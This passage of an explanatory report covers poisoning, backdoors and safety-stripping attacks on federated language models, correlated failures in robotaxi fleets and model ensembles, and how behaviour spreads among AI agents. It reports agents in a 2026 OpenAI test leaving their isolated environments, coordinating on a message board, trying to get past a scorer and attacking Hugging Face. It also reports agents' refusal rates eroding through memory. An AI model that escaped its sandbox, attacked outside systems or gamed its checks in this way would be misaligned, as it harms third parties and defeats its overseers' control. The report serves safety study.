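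Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested both kinds of attack under more realistic conditions. Their tests covered images, text and tables, and included uneven data, slow devices, unreliable connections and random selection of participants by the server. The attackers made up 1% to 10% of the participants and could not scale up their updates. Attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several either stopped working or visibly harmed the model's ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should measure an attack over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed in the round before.

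However, some of their arguments about probability are overstated. They consider a server that picks 10% of devices each round, and calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds. That is the chance that the server picks one particular device five times in a row. If ten of 100 devices are hostile, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

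Few operators seem to have adopted the defences that researchers propose. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, and only three of them list a defence against poisoning. Going without one may be reasonable for a keyboard with a billion users, but clipping reduces losses so sharply that even such a keyboard should probably use at least clipping.

Percentages are less helpful for small federations, since a single hostile member in a group of ten hospitals is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such attacks are unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their computers. They also simulated 50 organisations whose users supplied poisoned data, and found no effect on accuracy even with plain averaging. But contracts don't prevent mistakes, and an honest member can still bring in data that somebody else has poisoned.

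### Shared training of language models

The danger from other people's data is greatest with language models, because participants often train them on text from the internet. In federated fine-tuning, participants further train a finished language model and usually exchange only small low-rank modules. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which all ten participants were honest, but their data contained some poisoned examples that used a harmless word such as "Firstly" as a trigger. When 10% of the data was poisoned and spread over all ten participants, the backdoor worked between 93% and nearly 100% of the time. At 2% it still worked more than 70% of the time, and the model's ordinary answers hardly suffered.

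The backdoor's success depended heavily on how many participants had poisoned data. With the poisoning ratio held at 10%, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten had poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. In the paper's tests, Krum and a second filter kept the success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, even though the abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Above half, every defence failed, as expected of methods that look for a minority.

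Zhao, Hu and Liu found that the backdoor shows most clearly in the updates early in training. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned examples no longer produce much error, and affected participants' updates look almost normal. A server that starts checking late may therefore miss a backdoor the model has already learned.

Measuring poison as a percentage of the data may also be misleading. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In its tests on training from scratch, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but the number needed hardly rose with the size of the dataset. The models were not federated, and averaging may dilute a few examples held by one participant. Still, adding honest participants may protect a shared language model less than the falling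 percentage of poisoned data suggests.

An attacker can also undo a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) gave three of ten participants harmful answers to train on. A separate safety model classified the shared model's replies to harmful requests, and the proportion it labelled safe fell from 66% to 26%. The best of six defences, Krum, raised it only to 28%.

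Ye and colleagues think the defences fail because honest and hostile participants teach the model almost the same thing, which is to answer the user directly and in detail. When the honest participants' data came from three different sources, Krum gave two of those participants no weight. The experiment was also hard on the defences because the server selected only three participants per round. At least two of the three would have been hostile in about 18% of rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds.

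Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, had more success telling honest and hostile updates apart. When 30% of participants were hostile, the proportion of safe replies from a newer model fell from 76% to 15%, and Multi-Krum raised it only to 21%. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise hostile updates from the changes to the model's first layer, using examples of both kinds. The server gives less weight to updates classified as hostile, and keeps the old model if nearly all the updates in a round appear hostile. The best version of this defence restored the proportion of safe replies to 77%.

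These results are compatible if distance alone can't capture how hostile updates differ from honest ones. According to *FedGraph* (2026), honest participants' updates scatter because their tasks differ, while attackers with a common goal send similar updates. A rule that prefers updates with close neighbours may therefore choose the attackers' updates, as Krum did in the example with seven participants. Tao and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem, but it needs examples of hostile updates in advance and could miss an attack unlike any of them. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe the field as a "cat-and-mouse" game, in which attacks and defences keep changing to counter each other.

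### Checking updates that nobody may see

Medians, trimmed means, Krum and the classifier all require the server to see each participant's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes their attack easier, since the server can neither spot a strange update nor trace it to its sender. Clipping also becomes unreliable, because each phone has to shorten its own update before masking it, and an attacker will skip that step.

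Five of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list don't offer secure aggregation, so their operators can inspect everything participants send, which reduces privacy. Several methods allow some inspection while preserving some privacy.

The server can divide participants into groups and use secure aggregation within each. If the 100 participants from the earlier example are split into ten groups of ten, nine groups have an average of 0.1 and the attacker's group has an average of 9.1. The server takes the median of the ten averages, which is 0.1, so the attack fails even though the server never sees an individual update. However, each person's update is now hidden among ten instead of 100, and ten attackers, one in each group, would spoil every average. Smaller groups would allow the system to resist more attackers, but would give each person less privacy.

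Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a phone prove that the length of its masked update is within the limit without revealing anything else about the update. This makes clipping enforceable again. The proofs require extra computing power, and they are much easier to build for a simple limit than for a rule like Krum, which compares every update with the others. They also can't show that the phone's data are genuine.

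The protected hardware described in the previous section could run almost any defence. The approved program would take the median or run the classifier, then release only the merged model. Privacy would then depend on the hardware withstanding attacks such as TEE.fail.

Differential privacy limits poisoning as a side effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it weakened their attack but also made the model less accurate on its main task.

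The server can also repair the merged model instead of acting on individual updates. Ye and colleagues used another language model to write harmful requests with safe replies, along with ordinary questions and answers, then briefly trained the damaged model on 1,000 of these examples. The proportion of safe replies rose from 26% to 84%, higher than before the attack, and the model remained as helpful as before. The repair needs access only to the merged model, so it should work with secure aggregation. But whoever runs the server has to know what kind of harm to train against, and can't write examples for an unknown trigger word.

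Participants who suspect that their own data are poisoned can check them before training, and *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a way to do this for language models. According to the paper, one participant's data may not be enough to recognise the poison, because different participants may have different kinds, so they have a better chance if they cooperate. This defence suits the honest participants in Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiment, who would want to remove the poisoned examples if they knew about them, but a hostile participant would skip the check.

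## Why networked machines can fail at the same time

A single fault can stop a whole fleet at once if its machines run the same software, learn from the same model or need the same network, even when no participant is hostile. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It may leave the average number of failures unchanged, so a safety record that reports only averages can hide it.

### The same average with a much worse worst day

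Suppose an operator has 10,000 cars, and each fails on one day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and more than five fail on the same day only about once in four and a half years. If instead all the cars fail together, the average is still one failure a day, but the whole fleet fails at once about every 27 years, with no failures in between.

Most fleets lie somewhere in between. Let $n$ be the number of machines, $p$ the chance that each fails on a given day, and $r$ the correlation between any two machines' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the daily number of failures is

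$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent machines. The brackets add the effect of shared failures, and because each machine can fail together with $n-1$ others, even a tiny correlation has a large effect in a big fleet:

| Correlation $r$ | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 |

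Even with a correlation of only 0.01, when one car fails, the chance that any other particular car fails that day rises from 0.01% to about 1%. Among the other 9,999 cars, that means about 100 more failures on average. A test with ten cars would almost never reveal this correlation.

The standard deviation doesn't show how many cars fail on a bad day. It is about 10 whether 100 cars fail together on one day in 100, or cars fail almost independently except that the entire fleet fails once in a million days. More tow trucks would help in the first case but do very little in the second.

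### Cars that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began to stall at dark junctions. Their software treats an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

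Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

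Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Such backlogs can grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Hundreds of waiting cars can block a city, even though one cautious car makes a junction safer by waiting for an answer. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a general version of this problem, in which each agent's action is harmless alone but becomes harmful once the total passes a threshold.

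The cars in San Francisco failed together because they all relied on the same group of people for help, and the power cut made them need it at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile networks. This could have cut cars off from help altogether.

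Something similar may have happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads. Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, but local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

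The 凤凰网科技 news article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. The servers would then be another common dependency, but Baidu had still not published the cause when some suburban service resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The incident also affected other companies because China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, as San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

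### Faults that arrive with the software

Waymo issued a recall because its cars sometimes drove past school buses that were letting children on or off, although US law requires drivers to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software versions from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

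An ordinary software release therefore spread this fault. Learning may still have played a part, because driving software combines trained models with rules that engineers write, and a release can change either.

The same uncertainty applies to Waymo's later recalls. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars that all had the same fault, after incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. In November Waymo recalled its entire fleet, by then 4,488 cars, twice on the same day. One recall was again for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

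A simultaneous failure needs both a shared weakness and a shared trigger. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. A car shows this fault only when it meets a closed lane, and cars meet them one at a time, so a fault in every car doesn't necessarily make them all fail at once. A power cut, however, reaches hundreds of cars in the same hour. A backdoor, described in the previous section, is especially dangerous because the attacker can choose when to supply the trigger.

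Sometimes an update itself makes many machines fail at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its protection software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The file contained rules for detecting newly observed attack methods, so the update spread a kind of collective learning, although people wrote the lessons. The crash came from an ordinary programming error rather than from the lessons themselves. CrowdStrike's analysis found that the new rules used 21 inputs but the installed program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have.

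### Separate models with the same mistakes

Using models from different developers reduces the risk of failures caused by shared software only if the models make different mistakes. Recent studies of language models suggest that they often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In another collection, of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Random choice is a rather low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Even so, a backup model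 should catch the tempting wrong answers that other models choose.

Correlation also determines how much an average of several models improves on a single one. If all pairs have the same correlation $r$, then $n$ models are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. However many models there are, this can never exceed $1/r$. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula:

| Who makes the estimates | Average correlation of errors | Ten are worth | Limit |
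|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Fifteen small models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Models that grade other models' answers | 0.24 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 | 3.3 to 10 |

The forecasting figures come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and took the range for people from earlier research. The estimates of quantities come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), and the grading figure from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The tasks and error measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. None of the three groups of models is close to independent, though the graders are much closer than the others.

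When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other. A single model is the better choice only if the user knows beforehand which one is best.

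Here the shared faults do come from learning, even though nobody had connected these models in a fleet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points to several causes: developers train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models or train one model on another's output, and check their work with the same tests.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

The use of one algorithm by many decision-makers is called algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that such monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions.

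In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate tool, but the tool gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. Someone who recognises the star ranks all three correctly. Someone who overlooks the star ranks the candidate worth 1 first, the one worth 0 second and the star last. Each firm's staff recognise the star 70% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff, and the tool does so 85% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

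| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 5.05 | 4.60 |
| Firm uses the tool | 5.95 | 4.75 |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 4.75 each, when they could have had 5.05 each by relying on their own staff. The chance that at least one firm recognises the star is 91% when they judge independently, but 85% when both use the tool, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake.

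Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of staff accuracy, some more accurate tool will create this trap if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better, on average, when a less accurate rival has chosen first. The proof does not show that every more accurate tool creates the trap. In the example, the trap exists only if the tool recognises the star between about 83% and 91% of the time. Above 91%, both firms are better off sharing the tool.

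The loss may also be modest. It's about 6% in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

An average can hide what happens to particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had chosen interviewees at random. Random choice is a poor benchmark here because all the firms had the same job description, so 20 perfect judges would have rejected the same 75%. Rejecting someone everywhere is unfair if the models share a mistake about that person, but the exclusion rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

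The same reasoning applies to hospitals that train a model together. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same opinion if both hospitals rely on the shared model.

### Fast repair and decentralised learning

The best argument for networked fleets is that an operator can repair every vehicle at once, as Waymo tried to do after the San Antonio flood, whereas no regulator can retrain every human driver overnight. Waymo owns its entire fleet, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* points out, so it doesn't have to wait for owners to respond. A fleet might also be much safer on average than human drivers. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo cited its own figure of an 88% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse.

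However, sending out a repair is often the quick part. In the school bus case, Waymo updated every affected car within 12 days of the November release, but the fault had already been on the road for 77 days. Federal regulators had opened an inquiry 19 days before that release. Even after the repair, the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, looked into another incident with an Austin school bus on 12 January 2026. The problem with closed freeway lanes needed a second recall.

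A repair also has to reach the machines. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the file had already spread to millions of computers, and many kept crashing before they could download the replacement. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, sometimes one machine at a time.

Soltoggio and colleagues argue that many decentralised learners should be more resilient than one central model. If some agents break down, the others still have most of the knowledge and can teach replacements. Mistakes by small units should also do less damage than a mistake by one model that controls a large system. The argument is convincing for breakdowns, but for mistakes it depends on the agents remaining different from one another.

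Suppose ten robots meet a new hazard, and each has an independent 10% chance of handling it badly. On average one robot fails, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the robots pool their experience into one model that they all use, and that model has a 1% chance of handling the hazard badly, the average number of failures falls from 1 to 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 1%. This is an improvement for a warehouse that can tolerate all its robots occasionally failing at once, but it may not be for robots that are one another's only backup.

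Some ways of sharing remove more differences between machines than others. Federated averaging erases the differences that develop during local training, except in any personal layers, and gossip between neighbours eventually does the same. Agents that exchange masks can hold different skills, but they share one backbone, and if they all ask the best performer for help, they may all end up with its mask.

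Evidence on language models also suggests that interaction reduces variety. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) cites research in which interaction between agents amplified the assumptions they already shared. Soltoggio and colleagues' argument therefore applies better to a collective that shares selectively than to one that merges everything.

### Staged release and rollback

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few machines first and checking for problems before sending it to the rest. This would probably have stopped the CrowdStrike failure, because the faulty file crashed computers within minutes. The company has since started releasing such files in stages.

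Rare faults are much harder to catch. Suppose a new version makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 car-days. A trial with 100 cars for one day has a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Running it for 30 days raises the chance to 26%, and using 1,000 cars for 30 days raises it to 95%. The trial also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault, and one held during the summer holidays would meet few school buses. In San Francisco, the confirmation requests had worked well during smaller outages, so even a long trial might have missed the problem. Finding faults like this requires stress tests, such as a simulation in which every car asks for help at once.

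The main drawback of a staged release is delay. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, most of the fleet keeps that fault during 30 days of testing. Delay is a more serious problem for security companies, because attackers can use a new method against any computer that doesn't yet have the rule for detecting it. One compromise is to apply a simple restriction to the whole fleet immediately and test the full repair more slowly. According to Hale, Waymo had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes in late November and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime, which made trips slower.

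Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The operator has to keep that version ready and check that it still works with current maps, servers and hardware. Machines also need a small, separate recovery program that can restore the earlier version even if the main software won't start. Rollback brings back every fault that the newer version had fixed. In collective learning, it also discards the good lessons that arrived after the bad one.

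### Deliberate diversity

An operator can also run different versions on purpose. Suppose the 10,000 cars from the first example all fail together on one day in 10,000. If half the cars run another version that fails just as often but independently, the average stays at one car failure a day. The standard deviation of the daily number of failures falls from 100 to 71, and with ten independent versions it falls to 32. Mass failures become more frequent because more versions can fail, but each affects fewer cars.

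Several versions of a program can also check one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which three versions written by AI agents voted on each answer, and the average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131. In a separate study it cites, combining models brought less than half the improvement that would have occurred if their errors had been independent.

Switching suppliers does not reliably produce different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, which come from different developers, were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Retraining the same model from another random start also does little to make errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that two graders trained this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the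 second was worth only 0.11 of an independent grader.

Operators should therefore measure which models fail together. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), an algorithm that learned to combine 15 models gave more weight to models with unusual errors, and the weights were almost unrelated to each model's individual accuracy. Such measurements require questions with known answers, and past errors may not predict which models will fail together in a new kind of emergency.

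Running different systems on different machines is expensive because engineers have to build, test and repair every version. If the second version is worse than the first, it also increases the average number of failures. A company with one good driving system would need a strong reason to put a worse one in half its cars. It could reasonably vary only the parts most likely to fail in many cars at once, such as the network provider or the recovery software.

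### Stopping safely

Most driverless cars stop when they can't decide what to do. This is usually sensible for one car, but when many cars had the same problem at once in San Francisco, and probably in Wuhan, stopping blocked the roads. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. Remote workers who deal with each car separately may not see which ones are blocking others.

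One remedy is to make the cars less dependent on outside help. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the backlog, but a car that crosses without help can make a mistake that a remote worker would have caught. A Chinese safety standard, awaiting approval in mid-2026, would require cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection, according to 凤凰网科技. Cars would then need enough computing power and sufficiently reliable sensors to leave the traffic lane and park without a connection.

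The other remedy is to hire more remote workers. An operator has to plan for the number of cars that might need help in the same hour, which could be hundreds of times the usual number, and most of the added workers would have little to do on an ordinary day. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives wouldn't disclose how many remote workers it had per car or when it would have more. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 50-minute waits with a new state law that, he said, requires a response within 30 seconds. Meeting that limit during a citywide emergency would mean either paying for a large reserve of workers or keeping fewer cars on the road.

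## How behaviour spreads between AI agents that exchange messages and memories

AI agents that write to one another often have no trial stage, so a lesson or a mistake can spread before anyone has reviewed it. In a fleet of cars, every update goes through the operator, who can try it on a few cars first.

### Learning from text

A language model generates each word from its parameters and its context, the text it is currently processing. A different context produces different behaviour even though the parameters stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. The effect ends when the text drops out of the context, so agents that need to remember something write it to a file and load it again later. Other agents that load the same file learn the same information.

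A skill library stores working code instead of advice. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote a short program for each thing it learned to do and looked up the relevant programs when it started a new task. A different agent also did better when it had Voyager's library. On a message board, by contrast, anyone can post a question, a result or a guess, and readers have to decide what to trust.

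Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, describe such a group with one update rule. If $h_i$ is what agent $i$ currently knows or assumes, $e_i$ what it observes for itself and $d_i$ what it receives from the others, then

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\left(e_i^{(t+1)},\, d_i^{(t+1)}\right)$$

where $d_i^{(t+1)}$ depends on what all the agents knew at time $t$. One agent's mistake can therefore be part of another agent's input one step later. The function $f_i$ includes everything the model learned before it met the others, which is why Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that studying either the single agent or the group alone won't predict what happens. Theirs is a position paper, so it lists the benefits and risks without measuring them.

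Agents can also learn by training on text another model wrote. This does change their parameters, and it has a side effect, described below, that notes don't seem to have.

### How fast a lesson can spread

Suppose one agent in a network of a million learns a new behaviour, and every agent that has learned it passes it to one agent that hasn't each hour. The number of agents with the behaviour doubles every hour, reaching 1,024 after 10 hours and the whole network within 20. A review that starts with the first message and takes 24 hours would finish about four hours after every agent had learned the behaviour.

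This estimate is too fast for most real groups because it assumes that an informed agent always finds someone who hasn't heard yet. If agents contact one another at random, about half know after 20 hours, but many later messages go to agents that already know. The last ones hear after about 34 hours. Agents also stop running, garble the lesson, or work on tasks where it is useless. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and planted a harmful image in the memory of one. The image affected almost all of them after 27 to 31 rounds, which is between the two estimates.

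The doubling model can underestimate how fast behaviour spreads through a message board, because a single post can reach every agent that checks the board. The speed therefore depends on how often agents check it.

Checking before adoption slows the spread a lot. The table keeps the original assumptions, except that an agent adopts the lesson, and passes it on, only with a certain probability:

| Chance that a contact adopts the lesson | Informed after 24 hours | Time to reach a million |
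|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 20 hours |
| 90% | Everyone | 22 hours |
| 50% | About 17,000 | 34 hours |
| 10% | About 10 | 6 days |

A check that accepts 90% of good lessons and 10% of bad ones would therefore delay the good ones by less than two hours, and only about ten agents would have a bad one by the end of a day-long review. If agents also discard lessons, a bad one can die out by itself. For example, if a bad lesson has a 10% chance of adoption and each agent that has it has a 15% chance per hour of dropping it, the number of agents with the lesson shrinks by 5% an hour.

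The table treats each agent's check as independent. When all the agents run the same model, however, a note that gets past one of them will probably get past nearly all, for the reasons given in the previous section. A check that stops 90% of bad notes may then stop nine out of ten completely and let the tenth spread as fast as it would with no check. Holding every note until it has been reviewed avoids a race between review and spread, but the agents lose the speed that made sharing attractive.

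### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list, then trained a second copy of the original model only on the remaining lists. After this training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

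Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. The researchers took a model that gave malicious answers because of earlier training, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists. A model trained on these lists gave harmful answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on lists from a normal model.

The transfer depended on a shared base model. It worked when the writer and the learner had started from the same parameters and generally failed when they came from different model families. The reason is easiest to see for small changes. Let $\Delta$ be the change that gave the writer its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's output on some input responds to each parameter. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. Training the learner to copy the writer's output moves its parameters by $\eta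 J^\top J \Delta$, and the overlap between this step and the writer's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap between the learner's step and the writer's change is never negative, whatever the input is about. Suppose the writer's trait comes from changing two parameters by (1, 2), and the output on one list of numbers responds to them as (3, −1). The writer's and learner's outputs then differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the learner's step points along (3, −1). This moves the second parameter the wrong way, but the step still overlaps positively with the writer's change, and training on many lists brings the learner closer to the full change. In a model with a different starting point, the same parameters do different jobs, so the argument fails, much as averaging fails for networks that trained separately.

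Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. The language models that Cloud and colleagues used as filters could not reliably detect the trait. But the trait did not transfer when they put the lists in a model's context instead of training on them. A person who reads the notes that agents exchange therefore has a reasonable chance of spotting a trait the notes could pass on. For training data, the model that wrote the text and that model's history matter more than what the text says. The risk is greatest for fleets, since their machines normally share a base model.

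### Memories that make an agent less careful

An agent's behaviour can also change as it collects experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a coding agent on harmful requests before and after it had built up a memory of past tasks. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had attacked it or changed its parameters. An instruction to treat the memories as references instead of rules helped, but did not restore the original rate.

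One likely cause is that when an agent saves examples of tasks it completed, it builds up a long record of doing what users asked but no record of refusing. In another of the study's examples, a customer-service agent had records of refunds leading to good ratings, and it began to give refunds that customers hadn't requested. Checking each record for errors would not have prevented this, because the records were all accurate.

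The agents in these tests learned from their own experience. If a thousand agents shared the memory, the shift would presumably reach all of them, including those that had never handled a case like the ones in the records.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used one message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack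 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many agents in the test had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They used the board to look for a way to get a passing score anyway, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked.

The number of agents posting on the board at first grew faster than the doubling model predicts, then more slowly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, compared with 8 in the model. After six hours, 76 had posted, compared with 64 in the model. Between the third and sixth hours, the number grew at a rate that would double it only about every six hours. This pattern would be expected if the first posts quickly reached most of the agents looking at the server. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

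Habits spread between agents by copying, though not always at the first attempt. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever posted in it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had become too long. Eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third mailbox and copied the idea within minutes. The copy collected 124 entries. By 13 July agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

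A false belief also spread among the agents. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they assumed from a published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not set up. An agent stopped running once it submitted, so it couldn't tell the others how the submission had gone. The mistake therefore survived, like the robots' false warning about a safe ramp in the earlier example.

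Most agents on the board joined the attack only after one technique had worked. Participation was about 20% until a second agent reproduced the result and posted the reproduction, then rose to over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as established on the board. The reproduction served as a check on whether the technique worked, and its success made the technique spread faster. The agents' recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

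Some agents ran experiments that could only benefit others, at the risk of failing their own task, and left the results on the board. One agent acted as a main coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. As its activity fell, other coordinators took over, so stopping it would probably not have stopped the work.

OpenAI's own technical report traces the agents' habit of leaving messages for each other to May, when an agent that lacked a file during training left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. In early July, OpenAI moved to a fresh server without the old messages. Two days later, agents that had trained during the earlier period built a new message board in a different way. The tendency to write to each other had apparently survived the loss of the old messages. Training may have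 encoded this tendency in the agents' parameters, though neither report tests this.

People noticed the communication much later than the agents did. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the incident leaders did not yet see how significant the communication was. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the new board appeared and six days after Hugging Face had cut off access. Most of the agents had stopped running long before then. A large number had stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

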